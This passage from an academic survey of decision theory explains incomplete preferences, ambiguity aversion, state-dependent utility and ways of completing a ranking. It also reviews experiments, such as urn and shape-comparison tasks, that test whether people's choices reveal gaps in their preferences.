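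The argument for the left box relies on the fair coin, which gives each box an even chance of holding A or B. The left box adds the bonus in either case. By independence, improving both outcomes of a lottery improves the lottery, so the person should prefer the left box without having to compare A with B. This seems the stronger argument, because someone who takes the right box gives up the bonus without getting a better chance of either prize. The preference for the left box also satisfies Negative Dominance, the principle Lederman used to argue against independence, because A plus the bonus is better than A.

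When the coin may not be fair, the left box no longer has this advantage. If the probability of heads is 0.4, the left box gives a 0.4 chance of A and the right box gives 0.6. If A is much better than B, this difference matters more than the bonus.

### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Two-prize bets isolate beliefs only if each prize is worth the same in every state. This assumption is doubtful for many events that people care about. John, the smoker considering insurance, might value extra money more if he had heart disease, because he would have medical bills.

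Suppose John knows that his risk is exactly 25 per cent. He ranks all lotteries over money, but he is unsure how much extra money would be worth to him if he fell ill. It might be worth the same as if he were well, or up to three times as much. Let k be this multiple. In his evaluation of any act, money in illness has weight 0.25k and money in health has weight 0.75. He therefore compares acts as if money were worth the same in both states and his probability of illness were

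0.25k / (0.25k + 0.75).

This is 0.25 if k is 1 and 0.5 if k is 3. If the observer offers John two-prize bets on his falling ill, John leaves them unranked against lotteries with winning probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5. He still ranks all constant acts, since k changes the weights on the states but not his preferences among lotteries. An observer using the test would therefore attribute the gaps in John's ranking to imprecise beliefs, although his beliefs are exact and his tastes are imprecise.

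Asking John about more acts will not correct the mistake, because his whole ranking is identical to that of someone with settled tastes and priors from 0.25 to 0.5. Nau explains in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) that the rankings match because probability and utility affect preferences only through their product. Doubling a state's utility scale and halving its probability relative to the other states changes no preference. The problem also arises when preferences are complete, and Nau calls the usual assumption that prizes have the same utility in every state "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

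### Pairs of beliefs and tastes

Even someone who accepts that assumption faces another difficulty if preferences are incomplete. Anscombe and Aumann's state-independence axiom requires that a person who prefers one lottery to another supposing it will rain has the same preference supposing it will be dry, provided that rain has positive probability. For a complete ranking, this is enough to separate the person's probabilities from their utilities. Nau shows that, without completeness, a set of functions still represents the ranking, but the axiom guarantees only that at least one of them is the product of a prior and a utility function. In the others, the value of a prize can vary from state to state.

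Duarte (2026) explains in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* why a stronger condition is needed. An incomplete ranking contains only the comparisons on which all the functions agree, so a condition on the ranking need not hold for each function separately. Duarte finds the same problem in a theory where the consequences of acts are quantum measurements instead of lotteries, and needs a stronger condition there too.

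Averaging Ana's and Ben's opinions shows how such functions arise. Whenever Ana and Ben both prefer one option to another, so does the average of their expected utilities. Adding this average to the set therefore changes none of the person's preferences. The even average has these values:

| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of rain × utility of middle prize | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.065 |
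| Chance of dry weather × utility of middle prize | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.185 |

Dividing the average products by the average chances makes the middle prize worth 0.065 / 0.2 = 0.325 if it rains, but 0.185 / 0.8, or about 0.231, if it is dry. Because these values differ, the average is not a pair of one prior and one utility function. None of the other weighted averages is such a pair either, so the only pairs that fit the person's preferences are Ana's and Ben's.

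The proofs of the single-source theorems rely on convex sets. The set of pairs is not convex, so Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had to use more indirect methods. They also found that their axioms do not guarantee that any exact pair fits. Suppose the person adds two strict preferences to those that Ana and Ben share: the middle prize over a 0.1 chance of the best prize, and a 0.4 chance of the best prize over the middle prize. Ana regards the options in the first comparison as equally good, and Ben regards those in the second as equally good, so neither pair fits any longer and only averages remain. Some of these averages are as close to Ana's or Ben's opinion as one likes, and Seidenfeld and colleagues call such utilities almost state-independent.

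Nau avoids this result by starting from weak preference, but still finds that the usual axiom is too weak. In his example, there are three states, each with a probability of at least 0.1. Act X yields the worst prize in state 1, the middle prize in state 2 and the best prize in state 3. The person considers X at least as good as an even chance of the best prize, so its value is at least 0.5. They also have two further preferences, which imply that the value of X exceeds 0.5 by at least each of these amounts:

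- the probability of state 1 × (0.9 − the value of the middle prize in state 1)
- the probability of state 2 × (the value of the middle prize in state 2 − 0.1)

If the middle prize has the same value in both states, the two brackets add up to 0.8, so at least one is positive and X must be worth more than 0.5. Nau calculates that X is worth at least 0.564 under every pair of a prior and a utility function that fits the preferences. But the usual axiom also allows the middle prize to be worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, which would make both brackets zero. The person can therefore leave X unranked against a 0.54 chance of the best prize, although every such pair favours X.

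Teddy Seidenfeld fills such gaps by indirect reasoning. If preferring the 0.54 chance to X would lead to a violation of the axioms, the person should prefer X. Nau objects that people with incomplete preferences may find two options noncomparable, so ruling out one preference does not establish the opposite one. He adds that the indirect principle can still be a useful axiom, but he prefers to strengthen state-independence directly. With the stronger axiom, a set of pairs always represents the ranking, and the person in the example prefers X.

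With finitely many prizes, including a best and a worst, a simpler condition can replace Nau's axiom. Act f must be at least as good as act g if every lottery f might yield would be at least as good as g when received for certain. Together with independence and continuity, this condition also guarantees that a set of pairs represents the ranking.

However, John's ranking satisfies all of these conditions, because a single utility function with priors from 0.25 to 0.5 represents it. The conditions therefore would not reveal the mistake about him. They guarantee that some set of beliefs and tastes fits his ranking, but we need other evidence, such as his own statement that his risk is 25 per cent, to show that this representation misdescribes him.

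## Turning an incomplete ranking into a decision

John has to buy the extra insurance or go without it, even if he has no preference between the two. Someone who must choose between the red-ball bets f and g is in the same position. Gilboa and colleagues found conditions under which a person with Bewley's incomplete preferences chooses by the maxmin rule.

### Two relations for one person

Gilboa and colleagues give each person two preference relations, which they call objective and subjective rationality. The objective relation, f ≽* g, holds when the person can convince others that f is at least as good as g. It may be incomplete, and "objective" here means only that people can agree on the argument. The subjective relation, f ≽ g, holds when others cannot convince the person that it is wrong to choose f over g. This relation describes the person's final choices and is complete.

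A justified preference is like a statement with a proof. Transitivity combines a proof that f is at least as good as g with a proof that g is at least as good as h to give a proof that f is at least as good as h. Final choices do not each need a proof, but together they must not embarrass the person who makes them. For these choices, transitivity rules out cycles, because someone who strictly prefers f to g, g to h and h to f can come to see that something is wrong.

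Gilboa and colleagues assume that the justified relation satisfies Bewley's axioms, including full independence. For the final relation, they assume all the maxmin axioms except uncertainty aversion.

The two relations can also describe a group. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) considers a group that accepts a comparison only when all its members agree. If the members share tastes but have different priors, the group follows Bewley's rule, and its set of priors is the members' priors and all mixtures of them. The group may still need a second rule for decisions on which its members disagree.

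### Consistency and Caution

Two conditions connect the relations:

- **Consistency.** If f ≽* g, then f ≽ g.
- **Caution.** If c is a constant act and g ≽* c does not hold, then c ≽ g.

Under Consistency, final choices respect every justified preference. Gilboa and colleagues regard this as essential, since a person who ignores a convincing argument can be shown to be wrong. Under Caution, a person chooses known odds unless they can justify the uncertain act. Gilboa and colleagues call this assumption much more demanding.

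Their Theorem 3 states that the two relations satisfy all these conditions exactly when the justified relation follows Bewley's unanimity rule and the final relation follows the maxmin rule, with the same utility function and the same set of priors. Consistency ensures that the final relation uses no prior outside the justified set, and Caution ensures that it omits none. If it omitted any, the final relation would value some act g above its lowest expected utility over the justified set. A constant act with a value between the two would then rank below g, although the person could not justify preferring g to it.

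Gilboa and Schmeidler originally had to assume uncertainty aversion, but here it follows from Caution. In this model, people like hedges because of how they choose between options that their justified preferences don't rank.

### Filling the gaps in the red-ball case

The person's priors put the probability of red between 0.3 and 0.6. Their final choices follow in four steps:

1. They can justify preferring f to any sure utility up to 0.3, so by Consistency they choose f. They cannot justify f over anything higher, so by Caution they choose the sure amount. By continuity, f is exactly as good as a sure 0.3.
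2. The same reasoning makes g exactly as good as a sure 0.4.
3. Neither f nor g is constant, so Caution does not compare them directly. But a sure 0.4 is better than a sure 0.3, so by transitivity the person chooses g over f.
4. The mixture ½f + ½g has an expected utility of 0.5 under every prior. The person can justify treating it as equal to a sure 0.5, so by Consistency they choose it over both bets.

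Caution also gives a person with Bewley's preferences a reason to choose Ellsberg's known urn, since a bet on it offers known odds.

The final ranking violates independence, as the earlier hedging example showed, even though the justified one satisfies it.

Filling the gaps can also turn a strict preference into a tie. The person has a strict justified preference for f over a sure 0.3, but the two tie in the final ranking. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* points out that Consistency allows this, because it carries over only weak preferences.

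### A theorem with fewer axioms

Theorem 4 replaces Caution with a slightly stronger condition called Default to Certainty, which says that if g ≽* c does not hold, then c ≻ g. The final relation then only has to be assumed transitive, continuous and complete, because the other axioms follow.

If f yields a lottery at least as good as g does in every state, the person can justify f over g, so Consistency makes the final relation monotone. The two relations also rank constant acts the same way. If c is better than d, the person cannot justify choosing d over c, so by Default to Certainty they strictly prefer c.

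Each act is then exactly as good as some constant act. For f, the value of that constant act has to be 0.3:

- It cannot be 0.35. The person cannot justify f over a sure 0.35, so they would strictly prefer the sure amount.
- It cannot be 0.25. The person can justify f over a sure 0.3, which is strictly better than a sure 0.25.

The same argument shows that every act is worth its lowest expected utility. Certainty independence, the condition that variational preferences relax, therefore follows from this theorem. Someone who thinks the size of the stakes should matter has to object to either Default to Certainty or full independence for justified preferences, as Hill does with the $1 million bet.

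### Recovering an incomplete ranking

*Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci 2002; journal version 2004) instead starts with a complete ranking and derives an incomplete one from it. The complete ranking must satisfy all the maxmin axioms except uncertainty aversion, so the person may seek hedges or avoid them.

By their definition, a person *unambiguously prefers* f to g if

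λf + (1−λ)h ≽ λg + (1−λ)h

for every act h and every λ above 0 and up to 1. If mixing both acts with a third act reverses a preference, the opportunity to hedge must have affected it. Unambiguous preferences are those that no mixture reverses.

Suppose the red-ball person follows the maxmin rule. The table compares f, which is worth 0.3, with various sure amounts, before and after each is mixed half and half with g. The mixture of f and g is always worth 0.5.

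| Sure amount | Preferred before mixing | Value of sure amount mixed with g | Preferred after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | f | 0.325 | Mixture with f |
| 0.45 | Sure amount | 0.425 | Mixture with f |
| 0.55 | Sure amount | 0.475 | Mixture with f |
| 0.65 | Sure amount | 0.525 | Mixture with the sure amount |

Some mixture reverses the preference in each of the two middle rows, so those preferences are not unambiguous. No mixture reverses the preferences in the other two rows. Unambiguous preference therefore does not rank f against any sure amount strictly between 0.3 and 0.6, and neither does Bewley's rule.

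Ghirardato and colleagues prove that unambiguous preference is the largest part of the original ranking that satisfies independence. It follows the unanimity rule with a unique set of priors, C. For someone who uses the maxmin rule, C is the set of priors in that rule.

The original ranking then has the form

V(f) = a(f) × (lowest expected utility of f over C) + (1 − a(f)) × (highest expected utility of f over C).

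The weight a(f) lies between 0 and 1 and measures aversion to ambiguity. It can vary from act to act, but it must be the same for two acts that order the priors in C the same way from worst to best. Under the maxmin rule, the weight is always 1, so nobody with the same C can be more averse to ambiguity.

It is less clear that C describes the ambiguity the person perceives. Ghirardato and colleagues attribute every violation of independence to ambiguity, but people also violate it when they know the odds, so C is too wide. On the other hand, someone who notices ambiguity but ignores it will appear to have a single prior.

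*Ambiguity in the Small and in the Large* (Ghirardato and Siniscalchi 2012) extends the method to rankings that violate certainty independence. One example involves two states and a person who values each act at the average of its two utilities or at its lower utility plus a small amount, say 0.01, whichever is higher. If the utilities differ by more than 0.02, the average is higher, so the person treats most acts as if each state had probability ½. But for nearly constant acts, they look only at the worse state. An unambiguous preference must still hold when mixing makes the acts nearly constant, so C contains every possible prior. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi do not take a position on whether such priors reflect beliefs, attitudes or both.

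### Cautious expected utility

People with exact probabilities and several utility functions can fill their gaps in a similar way. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, start with an incomplete ranking of money lotteries of the kind that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok described. The final ranking keeps every weak preference in it, and a person who cannot rank a lottery at least as high as a sure sum takes the sure sum. Exactly one complete ranking does this while also being transitive, favouring more money and giving every lottery a sure equivalent. It values a lottery p by

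V(p) = the lowest certainty equivalent of p over the utility functions in the set,

where the certainty equivalent under a utility function is the sure sum that the function treats as equal to p. The coin flip for 100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of 50 under x and 25 under √x, so its value is 25. The person chooses any larger sure sum over the flip.

This rule compares sums of money because utility functions have no common unit. The maxmin rule avoids the problem because all its priors apply to the same utility function.

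Filling gaps in this way can produce the Allais paradox. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an example with the utility functions −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, in which options C and D offer the same prizes as A and B with a quarter of the probability.

| Option | Certainty equivalent under −exp(−0.0002x) | Certainty equivalent under x^0.8 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
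| B: 4,000 with probability 0.8 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C: 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| D: 4,000 with probability 0.2 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, and likewise C and D, so both pairs are unranked, as independence requires. The cautious person nonetheless chooses A over B and D over C, which violates independence. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, more than half of 95 subjects made both of these choices.

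The complete ranking satisfies a weaker axiom, *negative certainty independence*. If a person weakly prefers a lottery to a sure sum, mixing both with the same third lottery cannot reverse that preference. A preference for the sure sum may reverse, because after mixing that option is no longer certain. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking that prefers more money to less satisfies this axiom exactly when it has the cautious form.

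An observer may be unable to recover the person's original tastes from the completed ranking. In the coin-flip example, √x is more risk-averse than x, so it never gives a higher certainty equivalent, and the person chooses exactly like someone whose only utility function is √x. Those choices satisfy independence, so keeping only the preferences that survive every mixture leaves the ranking complete and does not recover the gap between 25 and 50. By contrast, the same method recovers all the priors of someone who completes Bewley's ranking with Caution.

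### The argument from completion

These results seriously challenge any sharp separation between incomplete preferences and ambiguity aversion. Suppose someone always chooses as the maxmin rule requires, with a probability of red between 0.3 and 0.6. They may have a complete ranking and dislike ambiguity, or they may have Bewley's incomplete ranking and choose known odds whenever they cannot justify the alternative. By Theorem 3, every choice they make fits both descriptions.

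Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say the same about tastes. The behaviour of someone who fills gaps in their ranking cautiously is "indistinguishable from that of a subject who starts with a complete preference relation". An economist who defines preference as choice could conclude that the two descriptions differ only in wording.

The argument assumes that the person fills every gap by the same rule. Someone who decides case by case may make choices that no transitive ranking fits, as in the earlier example of choosing the coin flip over 37 but 36 over the flip. Gilboa and colleagues mention a model by Michael Mandler in which psychological preferences may be incomplete, while choices are complete but may be intransitive. According to *Ever since Ellsberg*, nobody has yet built or tested a model that combines incomplete preferences with cycles and, like the standard theories, is based on independence.

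### Other ways to fill the gaps

Caution is also optional. A person can satisfy Consistency with many other final rankings, all of which respect the same justified preferences about the red ball:

| Rule for final choices | f | g | ½f + ½g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, with red between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Maxmin, with red between 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ¾ weight on lowest expected utility, ¼ on highest | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
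| Expected utility, with red at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest expected utility | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) studies completions of the kind in the third row. The person in the fourth row is not averse to ambiguity, and the person in the last row seeks it. Incomplete preferences therefore do not imply ambiguity aversion, which depends on how the person fills the gaps.

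The fourth row also shows a difference between the two approaches to deriving one ranking from another. The final choices satisfy independence, so the ranking derived by Ghirardato and colleagues' method has no gaps. In the model of Gilboa and colleagues, the person still has an incomplete justified ranking, and we can ask how that person chose 0.5 from the range.

Conversely, one final ranking can complete several incomplete ones. The twofold rule of Echenique and colleagues leaves more pairs unranked than Bewley's. They show that suitable completions of it value an act by a weighted average of its worst and best cases. The maxmin rule is one of these completions.

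In *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024) start with an incomplete ranking, which places one option above another only if both its worst case and its best case are better, and extend it to a complete one. They can recover the incomplete ranking from the complete one only after fixing the weight on the worst case because, as the earlier example of Hurwicz's rule showed, observers who assume different weights infer different ranges of probabilities from the same choices.

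Caution can also lead to a complete rule other than maxmin. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* obtains one by applying caution to another incomplete ranking.

These examples counter the claim that incomplete preferences and ambiguity aversion are the same thing. They do not help an observer who sees only maxmin choices, and they add to the number of incomplete rankings that could have led to those choices.

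### Testing for a convex completion

Choices can still rule out some completions. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) develops a test for whether a partial list of someone's preferences fits any complete, transitive and convex ranking. A ranking is convex if a mixture of two options is always at least as good as the worse of the two. The maxmin rule and cautious expected utility both produce convex rankings.

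If the list contains only strict preferences, the test requires every finite menu to contain at least one option that the list does not place strictly above any mixture of the menu's options. In a convex ranking, the worst option on the menu meets this requirement, because every mixture is at least as good as it. Someone who chooses by the highest expected utility strictly prefers both f and g to ½f + ½g, so they fail the test on the menu {f, g}. When the list also contains weak preferences, the test must account for options that are at least as good as some mixture. Quah and Tang's algorithm avoids checking every menu and needs at most as many checks as there are options that the list places strictly above something else.

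Quah and Tang applied the test to 103 people who had each chosen between 37 pairs of lotteries. They first required only that a ranking favour better chances of higher payoffs. The choices of 100 people fitted such a ranking exactly, and the same 100 fitted a convex one. They then also required risk aversion, meaning a preference for less spread-out lotteries with the same average. Only 20 people's choices fitted such a ranking, and 19 of those fitted a convex one. Deleting up to one choice per person raised these numbers to 46 and 34.

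People with gaps in their preferences would also pass the test if they filled the gaps by a convex rule, such as cautious expected utility, so passing does not show that a person had a complete ranking before choosing.

### When choice is not forced

Frick and colleagues describe the complete ranking as the one a person expresses "when forced to make a choice". The two descriptions can lead to different predictions when the person has other options.

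Suppose someone holds f and can swap it for a sure 0.4. With a complete maxmin ranking, they strictly prefer the sure amount and will swap. With Bewley's incomplete ranking, and Caution used only when they must decide, they may keep f or ask for more time. They might even pay a little to postpone the choice, which the maxmin person has no reason to do unless they expect to learn something. Gilboa and colleagues mention a completion by Igor Kopylov that builds on the idea of deferring a choice.

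Asking people for their reasons may also help. Someone with a complete maxmin ranking might argue that the sure 0.4 is better than f, while someone with an incomplete ranking might say only that they had to pick something. Gilboa and colleagues consider it an empirical question which arguments people find convincing.

Neither kind of evidence is decisive on its own. A maxmin person may keep f because swapping takes effort, and a person with gaps in their preferences may choose the sure amount even when they could wait. Researchers can investigate both possibilities, for instance by making swaps effortless or varying the penalty for delay. The argument from completion therefore holds for forced choices made by a consistent rule, but leaves open whether other behaviour can reveal the gaps.

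## Experiments on incomplete preferences and ambiguity aversion

Forced choices don't settle the question, so several experimenters have also let people leave the choice to a chance device if they don't want to pick either option.

### What a coin toss can mean

Suppose a person choosing between the red-ball bets f and g can also toss a fair coin to settle it. Someone with a single prior of 0.5 may choose the toss because they are indifferent. Someone with maxmin preferences chooses it as a hedge. Someone with Bewley's incomplete ranking may choose it to avoid deciding.

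The small-improvement test can rule out indifference, but hedging and indecision are harder to tell apart because both can lead a person to choose the toss repeatedly as the odds change.

### Twenty-one choices between two urns

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered 55 people, most of them students at Maastricht University, a choice between two urns of 100 red and black balls. Each person first picked a winning colour, and a ball of that colour paid €15. Urn A's known mix went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 questions. A colleague had filled Urn B and told nobody what was in it.

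In each question, participants could take Urn A, Urn B or a middle option labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", which gave them either urn with equal probability. A random draw at the end decided which of the 21 questions counted for payment.

Someone with a complete ranking that satisfies certainty independence should strictly prefer one of the urns to a toss between them in all but at most one question. Suppose a maxmin person values Urn B at 0.4. A toss between Urn B and a known 0.5 chance is worth 0.45, so they would rather have the known chance. A toss between Urn B and a known 0.3 chance is worth 0.35, so they would rather have Urn B. By contrast, someone who follows the unanimity rule, with priors from 0.33 to 0.47, does not rank Urn B against known chances of 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45, so they may choose the toss in all three questions.

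Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 participants who had turned down a sure win or accepted a sure loss. Of the remaining 35, 23 per cent never chose the toss, 29 per cent chose it once and 48 per cent chose it at least twice. Most of those who chose it repeatedly did so in consecutive questions, as the unanimity rule predicts. The results were similar with all 55 participants included.

These people might simply have found the options too close to call. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl replaced Urn B with a sure €7.50 for a new group of 50 people. After similar exclusions, 90 per cent chose the toss at most once. Some questions still offered options that were close in value, so carelessness about small differences doesn't explain the first result. However, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, describe an earlier experiment in which many people randomised over wide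 ranges even when they knew all the odds. The contrast between known and unknown odds may therefore depend partly on how the experiment is designed.

Cettolin and Riedl also considered whether people treat different probabilities as nearly the same. They estimated each participant's sensitivity to probabilities from choices about 33 other lotteries. Only 3 of the 17 people who chose the toss repeatedly were insensitive enough for this to explain their answers.

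In a third experiment, Urn B paid €20 instead of €15. Participants now chose the toss more often when Urn A offered a 55 or 60 per cent chance of winning. Incomplete preferences predict this, since a larger prize makes Urn B comparable to higher known odds. But someone with a complete ranking would also value Urn B more at €20, so the shift doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

### Would people pay for the toss?

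A complete ranking that violates certainty independence can also lead someone to choose the toss repeatedly. In the earlier example of variational preferences, the person's best guess is 0.5 and any other probability p carries a penalty of (p − 0.5)². This person values a bet on Urn B at 0.25. They value a toss between that bet and a known 0.25 chance at 0.3125, because the toss halves the amount at stake on the unknown urn. They strictly prefer the toss whenever the known chance is between 0.125 and 0.375, as it is in five of the 21 questions.

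This person would give up to 0.0625 of utility to have the toss. Someone with Bewley's ranking has no such reason to pay, because they do not prefer the toss to either urn. Halevy and colleagues explain that Cettolin and Riedl used this difference in a later experiment, measuring what people would pay to randomise and treating a willingness to pay of zero as a sign of incomplete preferences.

The published paper, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), reports that about half of all participants made choices inconsistent with a complete ranking that satisfies certainty independence. In the later experiment, about half of the participants with this pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest behaved in ways that fitted both explanations. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore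 showed clear evidence of incomplete preferences.

That fraction could be too high, because the hedger in the example gains only 0.0125 from the toss when the known chance is 0.35 and might not bother to pay for so small a benefit. The fraction could also be too low, because indecisive people may pay to avoid making a decision, which is consistent with Bewley's ranking. Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, link a preference for randomising to indecision in a bargaining game, where people can be torn between money and fairness. If indecision does make people willing to pay, a test that looks for zero payment will miss some people with incomplete preferences.

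### Bets on which shape is larger

Halevy and colleagues found a test that doesn't depend on payment for randomising. They showed people two shapes of similar size and let them bet on which had the larger area. A correct bet won 30 Canadian dollars and a wrong one won nothing. As with other two-prize bets, any gaps in people's rankings must come from beliefs.

In each round, participants answered three questions about the same pair of shapes:

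- Which known chances of winning are as good as a bet on the left shape? They could give a single number or a range.
- Which known chances are as good as a bet on the right shape?
- Which shape do they want to bet on? They could choose one or set the odds for a random choice between them.

If one of the first two questions counted for payment, the computer randomly drew a known chance of winning. Participants received the known chance if it was above their range and the bet if it was below. If it was inside the range, they received one or the other with equal probability.

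The table shows how the theories' predictions differ for the red-ball bets, assuming that someone with an incomplete ranking randomises whenever they cannot rank the options.

| Ranking | Answer for f | Answer for g | Sum of upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maxmin, with red between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Variational, with penalty (p − 0.5)² | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.75 |
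| Bewley, with red between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.3 |

In Bewley's model, if the probability that the left shape is larger ranges from a to b, the probability that the right shape is larger ranges from 1 − b to 1 − a. The upper limits therefore add up to 1 + (b − a), which exceeds 1 whenever the person gives a range. The average of the four limits is always 0.5.

Halevy and colleagues proved that the upper limits cannot add up to more than 1 for a broad class of complete rankings, which includes the maxmin rule and variational preferences. These rankings are convex and satisfy the weaker form of certainty independence described earlier. Let L and R be the two bets, with upper limits u and v. The argument runs as follows:

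1. At the upper limit for L, the person finds a toss between L and a known chance u at least as good as u itself. Likewise, they find a toss between R and v at least as good as v.
2. The weaker form of certainty independence lets us swap the known chances inside these comparisons. A toss between L and v is then at least as good as a toss between u and v, and so is a toss between R and u.
3. By convexity, an even mixture of those two tosses is also at least as good as a toss between u and v.
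4. The mixture contains L and R in equal parts, and half of each wins with probability ½ whichever shape is larger. Its overall chance of winning is therefore ¼ + ¼(u + v). The toss between u and v has a chance of ½(u + v).
5. A better chance of winning is always preferable, so ¼ + ¼(u + v) must be at least ½(u + v). This holds only if u + v is at most 1.

Someone who answers 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets breaks the rule. The mixture gives them a 0.525 chance of winning, but their answers imply that it is at least as good as a 0.55 chance.

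A wider class of complete rankings, which includes the smooth model with ambiguity aversion, keeps convexity but drops the condition used in step 2. These rankings allow upper limits of 0.4 and 0.8, for example, but still rule out 0.55 and 0.55. They also restrict how the third answer can relate to the first two. Someone who bets on the right shape with certainty finds that bet at least as good as an even toss between the shapes, which wins half the time. They should therefore take the bet over any known chance of winning below 0.5, so their lower limit for the right shape must be at least 0.5.

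### What 218 people answered

The participants, 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto, each completed 12 rounds online. Their answers fitted subjective expected utility, meaning expected utility with a single prior, in 53 per cent of rounds. In most of those rounds they were either certain which shape was larger or valued both bets at exactly 0.5.

Participants gave at least one range in 41 per cent of rounds. Of these rounds, 90 per cent were inconsistent with the narrower class of complete rankings and 43 per cent with the wider class. The upper limits added up to 1.26 on average, above the bound of 1. In just 0.5 per cent of all rounds, participants gave two single numbers adding up to less than 1, as the maxmin rule predicts, and also followed the rest of that rule.

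People who like ambiguity could also produce sums above 1, since they would overvalue both bets. But they would have no reason to hedge, whereas participants chose to randomise between the shapes in 91 per cent of the rounds in which they gave a range.

Regret is another possible explanation. Under the minimax regret rule, a person chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best they could have done. For the red-ball bet f, they would choose the toss for known chances between 0.4 and 0.5, the middle third of their probabilities. For g, the range would be 0.5 to 0.6, so the upper limits would sum to 1.1. The rule can therefore explain sums above 1, but only with fairly narrow ranges. Participants' ranges were 27 percentage points wide on average, and 73 per cent of them were inconsistent with the rule.

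The results fit Bewley's model better. In 51 per cent of the rounds with a range, the average of the four limits was between 0.49 and 0.51. But people who know little about the shapes may just place their ranges symmetrically around 0.5, which weakens this support. The limits would then average 0.5 even if the two ranges did not mirror each other, as with 0.3 to 0.7 for one bet and 0.45 to 0.55 for the other. Halevy and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test a particular theory of incomplete preferences.

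They could, however, divide up the reasons for randomising between the shapes, which participants did in 63 per cent of rounds:

| Explanation that fits the answers | Share of rounds with randomising |
|---|---|
| Indifference | 32% |
| Hedging, under some convex complete ranking | 38% |
| Neither, which suggests incomplete preferences | 30% |

The last figure could understate how common incomplete preferences are, because someone with gaps in their ranking may still give answers that happen to fit a complete one.

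Responses to one pair of pictures suggest that indecision differs from difficulty in seeing which shape is larger. Participants compared two squares and, in another round, two rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. They bet correctly about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles. But they valued both bets at 0.5 in half of the rounds with squares and only 18 per cent of those with rectangles. They gave a range in 32 per cent of the rounds with squares and 54 per cent of those with rectangles. Comparing the rectangles requires weighing two lengths against each other, rather than judging one length as with the squares.

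### One payment for many questions

These experiments asked people many questions and paid them for only one, which can provide a hedge. Suppose an experimenter offers both of Ellsberg's bets and tosses a coin to decide which one to pay. Someone who chooses the unknown urn for both bets, once on red and once on black, is in effect letting the coin choose the colour, which is the hedge described earlier. If they consider the two choices together, they have no reason to avoid that urn.

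Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether people combine their choices in this way. According to *Ever since Ellsberg*, they found that random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion and that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices. An experiment can therefore make ambiguity-averse people look as if they had a single prior.

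This is a smaller problem for Cettolin and Riedl, because each participant kept the same winning colour for all 21 questions and so could not offset a bet on red with a bet on black. Halevy and colleagues did ask about bets on both shapes. Their main theorems assume that people consider each choice separately, but they report that their results are robust to relaxing this assumption.

Combining choices also makes ranges unattractive. Suppose someone answers 0.4 to 0.6 for a bet. If the computer draws a known chance in that range, they get the bet half the time and otherwise a known chance that averages 0.5. If they had answered 0.5, they would still get the bet half the time, but the known chances they received would average 0.55. The single number is better under every prior, so even someone with Bewley's incomplete ranking should prefer it. The same reasoning counts against repeated tosses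 in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment.

People who gave ranges must therefore have treated each known chance as a separate choice, or failed to notice the better answer. Halevy and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative, because people who consider the whole question at once will appear to have no gaps in their preferences. But by the same argument, a range is a sensible answer only for someone who takes the questions one at a time.

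### Noise in people's choices

Randomising may also reflect what economists call stochastic choice, in which people apply a preference inconsistently. Someone who prefers one lottery to another but would choose it only 70 per cent of the time may give it a weight of 70 per cent when an experimenter lets them mix the two.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran an online experiment with 900 people. Participants first mixed two lotteries in any proportion they liked, and later mixed one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had made. Someone who had chosen the mixture because it was the best option should put all the weight on it in the second task, while someone with a noisy preference should keep favouring the lottery they had favoured before. In Adeney's account, people unsure of their preferences could skip the question and take a substitute lottery that the experimenter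 had fixed in advance but not disclosed.

Participants skipped 10 to 15 per cent of the first set of questions. In about half of the questions they answered, they put all the weight on one lottery. Of the answers that mixed lotteries, 75 to 80 per cent were consistent with stochastic choice, significantly more than random answers would produce, and less than 15 per cent were consistent with a strict preference for mixing.

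These results show that a preference for mixing is probably rare when people know the odds. They are less informative about indecision, because skipping a question meant accepting an unknown lottery, which could deter someone who was unsure what they preferred but disliked ambiguity. The experiment also did not test hedging against unknown probabilities, since all the lotteries had known ones.

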